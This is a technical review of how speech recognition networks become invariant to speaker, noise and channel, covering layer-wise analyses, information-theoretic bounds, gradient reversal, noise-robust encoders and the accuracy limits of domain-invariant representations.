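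where D multiplies the change in each weighted sum by the slope of the sigmoid at that point. For an output v⁺, that slope is v⁺(1 − v⁺). Taking lengths gives

‖δ⁺‖ ≤ ‖D Wᵀ‖ ‖δ‖.

The norm ‖D Wᵀ‖ is the largest factor by which the matrix D Wᵀ can stretch a vector. If it is below one, the layer shrinks every small change in its input.

The norm stays low because the sigmoid's slope and the weights are both small. The slope is at most 0.25, when the output is 0.5, and only about 0.02 when the output is 0.98. Many outputs in a trained network are near 0 or 1, where the sigmoid is almost flat. In a six-layer network trained on 30 hours of telephone speech, 98% of the weights after the input layer had a magnitude below 0.5. Yu and colleagues computed the norm over six hours of other recordings and found that it averaged less than one at every layer. If the norm were, say, 0.8 at each of six layers,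 a small change would shrink to at most 0.8⁶, or 26%, of its original length.

The maximum norm over the same recordings was above one. The norm has to exceed one for some inputs, because a "b" and a "p" can differ very little in the audio and must still produce different outputs. The network therefore amplifies small differences near a boundary between two speech sounds.

The derivation applies the same rule to a slight difference between two words as to a slight increase in noise, and the average norm doesn't show which of the two shrinks more. It covers only small changes, because the slope at the starting point is a poor approximation once a weighted sum has moved far from it. It also depends on the architecture of the time. Many current networks use skip connections, which add a layer's input to its output. A change δ then becomes δ + Jδ, where J is the layer's own matrix, and this can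 be longer than δ even when J shrinks every vector.

### Telephone audio in two networks

The telephone experiment compared two networks, one trained only on full-bandwidth speech and one with 197 of its 269 training hours converted to telephone bandwidth. Yu and colleagues took 40,000 frames from the test recordings and ran each through both networks, with and without the frequencies above 4 kHz. At each layer of each network, they measured the Euclidean distance between the representations of the two versions. The percentages below, calculated from their figures, give each distance as a share of the distance at the first layer.

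| | Full-bandwidth training | Mixed training |
|---|---|---|
| Layer 1 | 13.28 (100%) | 7.32 (100%) |
| Layer 2 | 10.38 (78%) | 5.39 (74%) |
| Layer 3 | 8.04 (61%) | 4.49 (61%) |
| Layer 4 | 8.53 (64%) | 4.74 (65%) |
| Layer 5 | 9.01 (68%) | 5.39 (74%) |
| Layer 6 | 8.46 (64%) | 4.75 (65%) |
| Layer 7 | 5.27 (40%) | 3.12 (43%) |
| Divergence between outputs (nats) | 2.03 | 0.22 |
| WER, full bandwidth | 27.5% | 28.3% |
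| WER, telephone bandwidth | 53.5% | 29.3% |

The network trained only on full-bandwidth speech gets more than half the words wrong on telephone speech, yet it shrinks the difference between the two kinds of speech by 60% from the first layer to the last. The network that handles telephone speech well shrinks it by 57%. In both networks the difference falls until layer 3, rises until layer 5 and then falls again, so these two profiles alone would not have shown which network would fail.

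The networks' outputs differ far more clearly. Yu and colleagues compared the probabilities each network gave to the 1,803 units of speech sound, using the Kullback–Leibler divergence, which averages the logarithm of the ratio between two sets of probabilities. The failing network's divergence was 2.03 nats, which means that, on a typical frame, removing the high frequencies divided the probability of the units it had favoured by about 7.6. For the network with mixed training, the probability was divided by about 1.25. At layer 7 the failing network's distance was only 1.7 times the other's, but its output divergence was nine times as large. The angle between the drift and the readout's weights could explain this, though Yu and colleagues did not measure it.

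They conclude that the network with mixed training learned to treat bandwidth as irrelevant and suppressed it over many layers. Their figures suggest that much of the suppression happened in the first layer. The distance there was already 45% smaller than in the other network, and later layers reduced it by about the same proportion in both networks. Perhaps the first layer learned to give less weight to the seven frequency bands that telephone audio lacks.

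The failing network had the larger raw distance at every layer, but raw distances depend on the scale of the representation. If one network places all speech sounds closer together, a distance of 3.12 in that network may be as serious as 5.27 in another. A fair comparison would divide each distance by the typical distance between two different speech sounds at the same layer, but Yu and colleagues do not report that typical distance.

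The results of their tests on speakers and noise also depended on what the training data contained. Older recognisers often corrected for the length of the speaker's vocal tract by stretching or compressing the frequency axis. This correction cut the WER of a one-layer network from 24.2% to 22.5% (7% relative), but that of the seven-layer network only from 17.1% to 16.8% (2% relative). The deep network had apparently learned to compensate for most of the variation in vocal tract length itself. Because WER measures only the network's output, these results don't show whether its layers discard information about the speaker's voice or keep it and use it to compensate.

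The noise experiment used Aurora 4, which consists of newspaper sentences read aloud and recorded with several microphones, with six kinds of noise added. A network trained on noisy recordings had an average word error rate of 13.4%, matching the best published system, while the same network trained on clean recordings had 30.6%. The test used the same six noises as the training set, at slightly lower signal-to-noise ratios, so the 13.4% applies only to familiar noises.

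### Voices and noise in later recognisers

Li and colleagues studied a different generation of recognisers, which turn audio directly into letters. One of them has four convolutional layers followed by five recurrent layers. The convolutional layers apply the same small filters across the whole recording. The recurrent layers process the frames in order and pass information from one to the next, so the output for one frame can draw on the rest of the recording. The researchers trained one copy on 100 hours of clean audiobooks and another on the same audiobooks with added noise, music and speech. They then rebuilt the sound from each layer and tested whether a speaker verification system could still recognise the voice. The table gives the system's equal error rate, which would be 50% if it were guessing.

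| Layer | Clean input, clean training | Clean input, noisy training | 0 dB input, clean training | 0 dB input, noisy training |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Convolutional 1 | 4.5% | 4.4% | 23.2% | 23.2% |
| Convolutional 4 | 6.8% | 7.2% | 29.8% | 28.6% |
| Recurrent 1 | 16.2% | 16.5% | 37.7% | 31.5% |
| Recurrent 3 | 32.9% | 30.0% | 44.6% | 34.9% |
| Recurrent 5 | 48.1% | 48.1% | 48.1% | 46.2% |

On clean input, the convolutional layers leave the speaker's voice almost intact, and the recurrent layers remove it. The type of training makes almost no difference, so a recogniser learns to discard the speaker's voice even without noisy training data. Listeners also found it hard to tell speakers apart in clips reconstructed from the noise-trained network after the first recurrent layer.

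The two networks differ when the input is noisy. At 0 dB, the noise masks the voice from the start. In the third recurrent layer, the error is 12 points higher for noisy input than for clean input in the clean-trained network, but only 5 points higher in the noise-trained one. The noise-trained network seems to have removed much of the noise by then, which uncovers some of the voice again. Speech rebuilt from the first recurrent layer supports this, since background piano music was still present in the clean-trained network's audio but mostly gone from the noise-trained network's. Noise therefore fades at an earlier layer than the voice, and only in a network trained on noise.

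Part of the narrowing is a ceiling effect. As error rates approach 50%, noise can raise them less, so the gap between clean and noisy input must close in the last layer whatever the network does. The recognisers were also weak, with WERs of 22.5% and 29.6% on clean test recordings.

Consistent with this, Stephenson and colleagues found that manifold capacity rose with depth for words and fell for speakers. They saw this pattern in two quite different networks. One was a convolutional network that picks one word from a list of 793, and the other was Deep Speech 2, which outputs letters and was trained on 960 hours of audiobooks. Before training, neither network separated words better in its later layers than in its earlier ones.

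When the convolutional network was trained to name speakers instead, speakers became easier to separate with depth and words did not. The architecture and the kind of audio were the same, so the choice of task determines which information the later layers make easy to separate. A network trained on both tasks at once learned to separate both words and speakers, although learning one task did not help it with the other.

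In the convolutional network, speaker capacity fell fairly evenly from layer to layer. In Deep Speech 2, it stayed level or rose slightly in the early convolutional layers and fell only in the recurrent layers, which is also where Li and colleagues' recogniser lost the speaker's voice. A recurrent layer can combine evidence from many frames, which may help it identify the word regardless of who is speaking, though neither study tests this explanation.

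Capacity for words rose because each word's cloud of points became smaller and flatter. The radius of the speakers' clouds hardly changed, but the clouds spread into more directions, which makes it harder for a flat boundary to separate one speaker from another.

### Why a representation of the task content alone is invariant

These experiments show that recognisers tend to discard information about the speaker and the noise. Achille and Soatto give a general reason for this in the bound I(z; n) ≤ I(z; x) − I(x; y), where x is the recording, y the word, n the nuisance and z a sufficient representation.

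1. The network computes z from the recording alone, so z cannot reveal more about the word and the nuisance together than it reveals about the recording: I(z; y, n) ≤ I(z; x).
2. The information about the pair splits into two parts: I(z; y, n) = I(z; n) + I(z; y | n), where the last term is what z reveals about the word to someone who already knows the nuisance.
3. The word and the nuisance are independent, so knowing the nuisance cannot make z less informative about the word: I(z; y | n) ≥ I(z; y).
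4. Because z is sufficient, it reveals as much about the word as the recording does: I(z; y) = I(x; y).

Substituting the last three lines into the first and rearranging gives the bound.

Suppose the four recordings of "seven" and "eleven", in a quiet room and on the street, are equally likely. A recording then carries two bits of information, one for the word and one for the place. The encoder that keeps the noise number has I(z; x) = 2, so the upper bound on its information about the place is 2 − 1 = 1 bit, which is exactly what it has. The encoder that discards the noise number has I(z; x) = 1, so its bound is 0 bits.

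Achille and Soatto also prove a near-converse. For any task, there is a nuisance for which the two sides differ by at most H(y | x), the uncertainty about the word that remains after hearing the recording. This gap is zero when the recording fully determines the word. In that case, a sufficient representation is invariant to every nuisance if and only if it is *minimal*, meaning that it contains as little information about the recording as a sufficient representation can. Any information beyond that minimum is about some nuisance.

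Ordinary training does not guarantee these conditions. The nuisance must be independent of the word, so spurious correlations between them violate the first condition. The representation must also be sufficient, and a network can be close to sufficient on its training data but not on a telephone line absent from that data. Achille and Soatto make the same point about test data that are entirely different from the training data. Minimality is the hardest condition to justify. The standard loss rewards correct answers but does not penalise extra information, so it does not directly push a network that gets every word right to discard the traffic noise.

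They argue that training by small random steps tends to limit how much information the weights store about the training data, and that under their assumptions this indirectly limits how much a layer's output can reveal about its input. To test this, they covered handwritten digits with ten small squares in random positions and trained classifiers with a penalty on the information in the weights. As the penalty grew, the last convolutional layer contained less information about the squares and no less about the digit. But ordinary recognisers lack the explicit penalty and noisy weights used in that experiment. Adversarial training penalises information about a chosen nuisance directly.

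### Shrinking without losing information

The bound has a more basic problem when applied to networks like the ones above. *Estimating Information Flow in Deep Neural Networks* (Goldfeld, van den Berg and colleagues, 2018) considers networks with no randomness in their layers and an activation function that always increases, such as the sigmoid. For continuous inputs, I(z; x) is then infinite at every layer, so the bound places no limit on I(z; n). For a finite set of equally likely inputs, I(z; x) is the same at every layer whatever the weights, apart from rare exceptions. With 1,024 recordings, for example, it is ten bits. Apart from those exceptions, such a network loses no information about its input in the strict sense. *The Information Bottleneck Problem and Its Applications in Machine Learning* (2020), a survey, adds that the common ReLU function, which replaces negative numbers with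 zero, behaves slightly differently but raises other problems.

This is because mutual information ignores scale. Suppose an encoder's noise number is 0 in the quiet room, and its value on the street shrinks from 2 to 0.0002. The two values still differ, so the representation still contains one full bit about the place. But a readout would need a weight 10,000 times as large to use that bit as effectively, and a very small disturbance would hide it.

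Goldfeld and colleagues therefore added a little random noise to the output of every unit, which makes the information about the input finite and sensitive to scale. With a noise standard deviation of 0.05, a network trained to classify handwritten digits made 50 errors on average, the same as without noise. In the noisy networks, this information sometimes fell during training. Whenever it fell, the representations of inputs from the same class had moved so close together that the noise blurred them. The same clusters formed in networks without noise. Earlier researchers who claimed to see networks compress their input had rounded the outputs into bins before measuring, and Goldfeld and colleagues show that this procedure, too, measures clustering.

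A network can also classify well when its design prevents it from discarding any information about its input. Jacobsen, Smeulders and Oyallon (2018), in *i-RevNet*, built an image classifier whose layers can be run backwards. Each block splits its input into two halves, p and q, and outputs q and p + F(q), where F is an ordinary stack of layers. Since q is part of the output, one can compute F(q) and subtract it to recover p, even if F itself is not reversible. (The network also rearranges the numbers between blocks.) The classifier mislabelled 24.7% of ImageNet photographs, the same as a standard ResNet, but needed 181 million weights against ResNet's 26 million. A reversible version with 29 million weights had an error of 26.7%. Reversibility may therefore reduce accuracy at a given size, though Jacobsen and colleagues had done little tuning. Their reversible networks still drew images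 of the same class together with depth, and discarded the remaining information only at the final step, which outputs the class.

A similar result holds for text. In *Language Models are Injective and Hence Invertible*, Nikolaou, Mencattini and colleagues (2025) prove that two different prompts have zero probability of producing exactly the same final representation in a standard transformer language model with smooth activation functions, trained from random weights. In GPT-2 Small, the smallest distance they found between the representations of any two prompts grew with depth. They also recover the exact prompt from the representations of all its words at one layer.

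When an experiment finds that a recogniser has discarded a voice, it shows only that the voice has become too faint or too scattered for a particular decoder, boundary or probe to pick up. That is often what matters in practice, because the network's own readout also has limited precision. But a later layer, or training on a new task, may be able to amplify what a linear probe misses.

### Current speech encoders

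The stacks of sigmoid layers and the small recurrent networks are now obsolete. Many systems today start from a *self-supervised* encoder, which learns from unlabelled audio, typically by predicting stretches of speech that have been masked. *INSIDESSL* (Sadok and Alameda-Pineda, 2026) compared several of these encoders, all built from transformer layers, with 12 in the standard size. Wav2Vec2 is trained to pick out the correct code for a masked stretch from a set of wrong ones. HuBERT predicts labels made by grouping similar sounds. WavLM does the same, but it receives audio with added noise or a second speaker and is trained to predict the labels of the clean original. Data2vec predicts another network's representations.

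They made two altered copies of each of 2,620 audiobook recordings. Each copy had a 70% chance of receiving each of four changes: random noise, a pitch shift of up to four semitones, a change in volume and the removal of short stretches. At each layer they then scored how well a frame in one copy matched the corresponding frame in the other. With aₙ and bₙ for frame n in the two copies and s for cosine similarity, the score, called the InfoNCE loss, is

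L = −(1/N) Σₙ log [ exp(s(aₙ, bₙ)/0.1) / Σₖ≠ₙ exp(s(aₙ, bₖ)/0.1) ].

The loss is low when each frame is much closer to its own counterpart than to other frames. Because it compares similarities within a layer, it avoids the scale problem of raw distances.

In the standard versions of HuBERT and WavLM, the loss dropped within the first fifth of the layers and stayed low to the end. In Wav2Vec2 and data2vec, it also dropped early but rose sharply at about 90% of the depth. In Wav2Vec2, the average loss rose from about 1 to about 3 over the last two layers for every kind of change. The older rule that invariance increases with depth therefore fails in the final layers of Wav2Vec2 and data2vec, where invariance should be greatest.

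WavLM was less affected than Wav2Vec2 by most changes, as expected from its training on noisy audio. Its sensitivity to random noise and pitch shifts fell with depth. Removing stretches of audio kept the loss high at all depths in both encoders, which makes sense because it removes some of the speech itself. A larger WavLM, with 24 layers, started with a much higher loss than the standard one and reached its lowest loss only in the final layers. Training the standard size on 94,000 hours of audio instead of 960 made little difference. Results for a given layer, or even a given relative depth, in one encoder are therefore a poor guide to another.

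The late rise in Wav2Vec2 has at least two possible explanations. Sadok and Alameda-Pineda suggest that its last layers become sensitive to acoustic detail again because its training task requires fine distinctions. They also found that the frames of a recording collapse into very few directions in the same layers, which could also explain the rise. If all frames point almost the same way, a frame is no closer to its counterpart than to any other, so the loss is high even though noise barely moves the frames. With 1,000 frames in complete collapse, the loss would be log 999, or about 6.9. Kovalev and Manocha found that last-layer distances in a larger relative of Wav2Vec2 were about a thousand times smaller than those in other encoders, which is what a collapse would produce. Data2vec shows no such collapse, so its rise needs another explanation.

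Sadok and Alameda-Pineda then looked at data2vec after fine-tuning for speech recognition on ten minutes, 100 hours or 960 hours of transcribed speech. The loss rose with depth in all three versions and ended highest in the 960-hour one. They interpret this as the network moving away from its original objective towards the new task. More recognition training appears to have made the final layers less invariant, the opposite of what happened in the older recognisers.

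The score itself may cause part of this. If a layer represented only which speech sound a frame contains, identically in both copies and at right angles for different sounds, it would be perfectly invariant to noise and pitch. But if 50 of the 1,000 frames contained the same sound, each of them would match 49 others as well as it matched its true counterpart, and the loss would be about log 49, or 3.9. A layer that also kept the details that make each frame unique could have a loss of about −3.1. Training for transcription rewards a network for treating all instances of a sound alike, so it could raise the loss while making the output more invariant to noise and pitch. Shen and colleagues found that speaker identity fades near the end of a Wav2Vec2 network tuned for transcription, which fits this explanation. Word error rates for the fine-tuned versions would help to test it, but Sadok and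 Alameda-Pineda do not report them.

Linear probes identified speech sounds best from layers 7 and 8 of 12 in the standard WavLM and HuBERT, and from layer 4 in data2vec. Pitch and, broadly, speaker identity were easiest to read from the early layers. Both became harder to read with depth, but in WavLM and HuBERT pitch remained partly readable through the last layer. *INSPIRE* (2026), a benchmark for searching speech recordings, finds a similar decline in the larger versions of WavLM and HuBERT, where searches for a speaker work best using the lower and middle layers. However, *Analyzing the relationships between pretraining language, phonetic, tonal, and speaker information* (2025) reports that in wav2vec 2.0 models the speaker was easiest to identify in the early layers and sometimes also in the final one, so the decline is not universal.

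*Interpreting Speaker Characteristics in the Dimensions of Self-Supervised Speech Features* (2026) finds that some of the information that remains in WavLM's representations lies along single directions, which follow the pitch of the voice, its intensity or the level of noise. Changing one of them leaves unrelated characteristics of the voice unchanged. WavLM therefore still encodes the noise level, even though it was trained to handle noise. Whisper, which was trained on transcribed recordings of very mixed quality, is a stronger counterexample to the idea that a robust recogniser must discard noise.

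## Training a network to be invariant, and the limits of doing so

Ordinary training leaves much nuisance information even in an accurate network. Researchers have tried to remove it by adding a second training objective. The best-known method is *gradient reversal*, which Ganin and Lempitsky introduced in 2015. The survey *Toward Fair Speech Technologies* (2026) describes it as the typical way to remove traces of a speaker's demographic group from speech representations.

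### Gradient reversal

The method adds a side classifier to the encoder and the readout. The side classifier receives the encoder's representation and tries to name the condition, such as "quiet room" or "street". If θₑ, θᵣ and θₛ are the weights of the encoder, the readout and the side classifier, the total loss is

L = L_words(θₑ, θᵣ) − λ L_cond(θₑ, θₛ).

L_words is the transcription loss, L_cond is the side classifier's loss at naming the condition, and λ sets how much hiding the condition counts. Training proceeds in small steps:

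1. A recording passes through the encoder, and both the readout and the side classifier receive the result.
2. The readout changes its weights to reduce L_words, and the side classifier changes its weights to reduce L_cond.
3. Both losses send a gradient back to the encoder. The gradient tells the encoder how to change its weights to reduce a loss, but a reversal step first multiplies the side classifier's gradient by −λ.
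4. The encoder therefore changes its weights to transcribe better and to make the condition harder to name: θₑ ← θₑ − η(∂L_words/∂θₑ − λ ∂L_cond/∂θₑ), where η is the step size.

After training, the side classifier is no longer needed.

A one-number example shows why this can go wrong. Suppose the encoder represents street recordings as the number a and quiet-room recordings as −a. The side classifier multiplies this number by b and applies the sigmoid to get the probability of "street". Its loss is log(1 + exp(−ab)) for both kinds of recording. Without the transcription loss, and with λ = 1, η = 0.1 and a = b = 1 at the start, both gradients are −0.27, so the side classifier raises b to 1.027 and the encoder lowers a to 0.973.

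The encoder shrinks a to zero, where the noise information is gone. But by then b has grown to about 1.41, which pushes a below zero. The side classifier now gets every recording wrong, although a newly trained classifier could read the condition perfectly from the sign. With very small steps, a² + b² stays constant, so the two weights circle the solution forever. Other effects in real training can damp this motion, but a side classifier's failure does not prove that the information is gone.

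*SISER* (2026), which tries to hide the speaker from an emotion recogniser, points out a related weakness. The reversed gradient rewards the encoder for any wrong answer from the side classifier, so the encoder can succeed by making all speakers resemble one speaker. Rewarding the encoder when the side classifier gives every speaker the same probability avoids this. *SISER* also notes that most earlier work used shallow side classifiers, which are easier to fool.

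### Hiding noise and speakers from a recogniser

*Adversarial Multi-task Learning of Deep Neural Networks for Robust Speech Recognition* (Shinohara, 2016) proposed this kind of training to strengthen the invariance to noise that recognisers already develop in their higher layers. Serdyuk and colleagues tested a similar method the same year on Aurora 4, the newspaper sentences with six kinds of added noise, and varied how many of the six appeared in training. According to *Learning Noise-Invariant Representations for Robust Speech Recognition* (2018), they found the largest gains when training included only a few noises, so that most of the test noises were new to the network. With all six in training, adversarial and ordinary training did not differ significantly. This limits the method's practical value, since it is easy to add many noises to training data.

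Some earlier researchers had improved speech recognisers by training them to hide the speaker's identity, and others by training them to predict it as a second task. Adi, Zeghidour and colleagues (2018) compared the two methods in *To Reverse the Gradient or Not*. The comparison is unusually clean because the methods differ only in the sign of the gradient that a side classifier, which predicts the speaker, sends to the encoder. Adi and colleagues tried both on a 17-layer network trained on 81.5 hours of read newspaper text from 283 speakers, attaching the side classifier after layer 2, 8 or 15.

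| Training | Side classifier after layer | WER, development set | WER, test set |
|---|---|---|---|
| Transcription only | none | 9.7% | 5.9% |
| Predict the speaker | 2 | 9.9% | 5.8% |
| Predict the speaker | 8 | 9.8% | 5.9% |
| Predict the speaker | 15 | 10.1% | 5.7% |
| Hide the speaker | 2 | 9.9% | 5.7% |
| Hide the speaker | 8 | 10.0% | 5.8% |
| Hide the speaker | 15 | 9.8% | 5.6% |

Training the encoder to hide the speaker and training it to predict the speaker both left the WER almost unchanged, with slightly worse results on one set and equal or slightly better results on the other. If speaker information in the encoder caused many errors, hiding it should have lowered the WER and predicting it should have raised it. Adi and colleagues suggest that both kinds of training act as a general constraint on the weights, which can reduce overfitting whatever the constraint is. Even in the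 network trained only to transcribe, the speaker became harder to identify in deeper layers, so there was less speaker information to hide.

Reversing the gradient from the start could make training diverge, so they trained the recogniser first, then the side classifier alone, and then both together while slowly raising λ from 0 to 0.2. They also added about 35 hours of untranscribed speech from 132 new speakers, which they used only to hide the speaker's identity. This cut the share of wrong letters on the development set from 7.2% to 6.8–6.9%, but the test WER rose to 6.0–6.3%.

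Hiding the speaker is also useful for privacy. A phone could run the encoder and send only the representation to a server for transcription. Srivastava, Bellet and colleagues (2019), in *Privacy-Preserving Adversarial Representation Learning in ASR*, trained such an encoder to hide which of 251 speakers was talking. They then froze the encoder and trained the side classifier further to make sure the classifier was capable. It identified the speaker with 2.5% accuracy, compared with 46.3% when the encoder was trained only to transcribe.

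Srivastava and colleagues then tried speaker verification on people who were not among the 251. A verification system trained on the ordinary encoder's output had an equal error rate of 23.07%. On the adversarial encoder's output, the rate was 19.56%, so new speakers had become slightly easier to recognise. The WER also rose from 10.9% to 12.5%. They suggest several possible causes, including too few speakers in training and a side classifier that was too weak or learned the wrong task. The encoder had learned to defeat one kind of classifier on one set of voices, but its output still contained information that identified speakers.

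### Matching the representations directly

With matched recordings, a side classifier is unnecessary, because the training loss can penalise drift itself. *Learning Noise-Invariant Representations* did this in 2018 by penalising the distance between a recogniser's representations of clean and noisy versions of the same speech. Ahn, Jang and Kim (2025), in *HuBERT-VIC*, applied the idea to HuBERT, the self-supervised encoder. They kept one copy of HuBERT frozen and gave it clean speech, while a second copy received the same speech with added noise. For n frames with clean representations zᵢ and noisy ones z′ᵢ, the invariance term is

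s = (1/n) Σ ‖zᵢ − z′ᵢ‖².

The full loss is HuBERT's usual loss plus 5s + v + c. The term v penalises any number in the representation that hardly varies between frames, and c penalises pairs of numbers that rise and fall together. Ahn and colleagues then fine-tuned the encoder on 100 hours of clean transcribed audiobooks and tested it with background speech, music and everyday sounds at signal-to-noise ratios from 0 to 15 dB.

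| Encoder | WER in noise | WER on clean speech |
|---|---|---|
| HuBERT, trained on clean speech | 16.4% | 3.4% |
| HuBERT, trained further on noisy speech | 7.3% | 4.3% |
| HuBERT-VIC | 5.6% | 3.4% |

Adding noise to the training data gave most of the improvement but made recognition of clean speech somewhat worse. The extra terms improved noisy recognition further and eliminated the loss on clean speech. In a separate test with two of the noise categories, the extra terms together lowered the noisy WER from 5.4% to 4.2%, and the invariance term alone lowered it to 4.4%. The other two terms come from a method in which both copies learn, so both could drift towards a constant output. Freezing one copy prevents this, which may be why those two terms added so little here. The test used the same three categories of noise as the training, so the results show little about unfamiliar kinds. Ahn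 and colleagues measured only transcription, so their results would not show any loss of information about the speaker or tone of voice.

Gopal, Anshul and colleagues (2025), in *Explainable Disentanglement on Discrete Speech Representations for Noise-Robust ASR*, separate the noise instead of destroying it. They place a small trainable module between Whisper's encoder and decoder and leave Whisper itself unchanged. For each 40-millisecond slice of audio, the module computes a vector q and replaces it with the nearest entry Q(q) in a learned list of 1,024 vectors. Only Q(q) goes on to the decoder. The remainder,

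R = q − Q(q),

goes to a classifier that learns to name the noise. Other parts of the loss pull the decoder's input towards the representation of the clean recording. The classifier identified the noise type from R with 98.23% accuracy on validation recordings containing noises from the training set.

On five new noises, the separation method reduced Whisper's WER from 13.72% to 2.47%. Most of this improvement has nothing to do with noise, because unmodified Whisper had a WER of 12.79% on the clean versions of the same recordings. Noise therefore accounted for less than one percentage point of its errors. A plain trainable module with no list of vectors and no noise classifier reached 3.78%. It had a lower WER than the separation method on three of the five noises, and its worse average came almost entirely from bus noise, where its WER was 10.68% and the separation method's was 1.86%. The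 method clearly extracts the noise, but its benefit for recognition is uncertain.

The most thorough removal of nuisance information comes from a speech *tokeniser*, a program that turns audio into a sequence of codes so that a language model can process speech much as it processes text. Wagner, Thallinger and colleagues (2026), in *Content is What Remains*, reason that if many people say the same sentence in different conditions, the words are all that their recordings share. They fine-tuned HuBERT on such parallel recordings with three losses:

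- The first stretches two recordings of a sentence in time until they line up, and penalises the remaining distance between them.
- The second pulls together representations of the same word and pushes apart those of words that sound different.
- The third requires a small decoder to recover the speech sounds from the representation.

The second and third losses are needed because an encoder that outputs the same vector for every input would minimise the first loss. In a later stage, the network learns to give every recording of a sentence the same sequence of codes, drawn from a list of 200.

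A classifier trained to identify the speaker was 93.1% accurate on HuBERT's representations and 1.2% accurate on the new encoder's. Wagner and colleagues do not report chance accuracy, and they did not run the verification test that exposed the problem in Srivastava and colleagues' encoder. The new encoder produced a single code for two kinds of noise that were absent from training. The word error rate also fell, but a comparison with simpler versions of the encoder suggests that invariance was not the main reason. One version used only the decoder loss, and another used only CTC, a standard loss for matching audio to a sequence of labels when their timing is unknown.

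| Encoder | Speaker classifier | WER from representations | WER from codes |
|---|---|---|---|
| HuBERT | 93.1% | 10.99% | 21.37% |
| CTC loss only | 43.0% | 10.77% | 12.01% |
| Decoder loss only | 20.1% | 10.08% | 17.93% |
| All losses | 1.2% | 9.79% | 12.13% |

The CTC version kept far more of the speaker's voice than the full version and had almost the same WER from codes. The full version was better at distinguishing similar speech sounds, with an error rate of 4.0% against 7.3% when one person speaks them. Its codes were also easier to predict, which matters for a language model that generates speech. But it lost information about tone of voice, and accuracy at naming the speaker's emotion fell from 55.4% to 32.1%. That loss is harmless for transcription, but a voice assistant that should notice when a caller is upset would be losing task content.

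Parallel recordings are scarce in most languages. Synthetic speech can apparently replace many of them, since a version that paired each real recording only with synthetic ones had a word error rate of 12.41% from codes.

### When invariance must cost accuracy

In some cases, no training method can make a representation invariant without causing errors. Suppose researchers train a network to detect an illness from speech. Half the people in their clinical recordings (the source data) are ill, compared with only 10% of those in the screening programme where they will use the network (the target data). To make the network robust, they train it so that its representations have exactly the same distribution in both sets.

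Any classifier that uses only these representations must then label the same share of people as ill in both settings. If it labels a share q as ill in a setting where the true share is p, at least a fraction |q − p| of its answers there are wrong.

| Share called ill | Minimum error, source | Minimum error, target | Sum |
|---|---|---|---|
| 50% | 0% | 40% | 40% |
| 30% | 20% | 20% | 40% |
| 10% | 40% | 0% | 40% |
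| 0% | 50% | 10% | 60% |

The two error rates sum to at least 40 percentage points whatever q is, because |q − 0.5| + |q − 0.1| ≥ 0.4. So a program that makes no errors on the clinical recordings will give the wrong result to at least 40% of the people it screens. *Inherent Tradeoffs in Learning Fair Representations* (Zhao and Gordon, 2019) proves the general rule for two groups of people rather than two datasets, but the mathematics is the same.

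Zhao, Tachet des Combes and colleagues (2019), in *On Learning Invariant Representation for Domain Adaptation*, prove a bound that also covers imperfect alignment. Let ε_S and ε_T be the error rates on source and target data, and let d be the Jensen–Shannon distance, which is 0 for identical distributions and 1 for distributions that do not overlap. If the answers Y differ between the two datasets by at least as much as the representations Z do, then

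ε_S + ε_T ≥ ½ [d(Y_S, Y_T) − d(Z_S, Z_T)]².

For shares of 50% and 10%, d(Y_S, Y_T) is about 0.38, so with perfect alignment the bound is about 7 points, much weaker than the 40 points that the direct argument gives. Zhao and colleagues acknowledge that their bound is not the tightest, but it is useful for showing that closer alignment raises the minimum error.

Like the street noise that always accompanied "eleven", the dataset here carries information about the answer, so an encoder that removes information about the dataset must also remove some information about the answer.

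Equal proportions do not guarantee success either. Zhao and colleagues construct an example in which the source inputs lie between −1 and 0 and the target inputs between 1 and 2. The upper half of the source inputs and the lower half of the target inputs are positive. The simple rule "positive between −0.5 and 1.5" classifies both datasets perfectly. But an encoder that shifts both onto the interval from 0 to 1 aligns them exactly and puts source positives on top of target negatives. Every classifier is then wrong about each point in exactly one of the two datasets, so its two error rates sum to 100%. The bound is still zero, because half the answers are positive in both datasets. A recogniser would make the equivalent mistake if it aligned "seven" on the street with "eleven" in the quiet room.

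They also trained digit classifiers with gradient reversal on three image collections that contain the ten digits in different proportions. Accuracy on the target collection rose quickly, then slowly declined while accuracy on the source training data kept improving. This fits the theory, although misaligned classes could produce the same curve.

*Domain Adaptation with Conditional Distribution Matching and Generalized Label Shift* (2020) concludes that methods of this kind are fundamentally flawed when the proportions of answers differ between the source and target data. It proposes aligning the representations within each class instead, which is harder because the target data have no labels. *Support and Invertibility in Domain-Invariant Representations* (2019) argues that full alignment is too strict when the two datasets already overlap, and gives examples where ordinary training on the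 source data does better.

### Where invariance still helps

These objections don't apply to matched recordings, because the clean and noisy sets contain the same answers in the same proportions, and the pairing ensures that "seven" is aligned with "seven". HuBERT-VIC and the parallel-recording tokeniser both have this protection, but gradient reversal on unmatched data has to rely on the answers occurring in similar proportions in the two sets.

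They are probably similar in the brain implants studied by Zhang, Sabatini and colleagues (2026), in *ALIGN*. Electrodes in the brains of two people with ALS, a disease that causes paralysis, recorded activity while they tried to speak, and a network turned this activity into speech sounds and then text. The signals change from day to day as electrodes shift, but the mix of English speech sounds should change little. Data are also scarce, since one participant recorded 10,850 sentences over 24 sessions, and each new day of calibration is a burden. Zhang and colleagues used gradient reversal to hide which day a signal came from, and lowered error rates for speech sounds and words on later, unseen days. They also stretched the training signals in time, so gradient reversal may not explain all of the improvement.

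Gradient reversal does not always help with small datasets. Kaloga and Kodrasi (2026), in *Discriminator-free adversarial domain adaptation for robust speech classification*, trained emotion classifiers on one collection of speech and adapted them to another without using the second collection's labels. They measured recall, the share of each emotion's examples that the classifier identifies, averaged over the emotions. Standard gradient reversal lowered recall by an average of 0.1 points across six pairs of English collections. Across twelve pairs in different languages, it lowered recall by 8.2 points on average and by 25.6 in the worst case.

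Their own method compares the two collections using the emotion classifier's predictions instead of a side classifier, and trains the encoder to make predictions on the new collection as confident and varied as those on the old one. This raised recall by 7.3 points within English and 5.0 points across languages, although it still lowered recall in several pairs. Much of the damage therefore seems to come from the standard gradient reversal method rather than from the goal of invariance.

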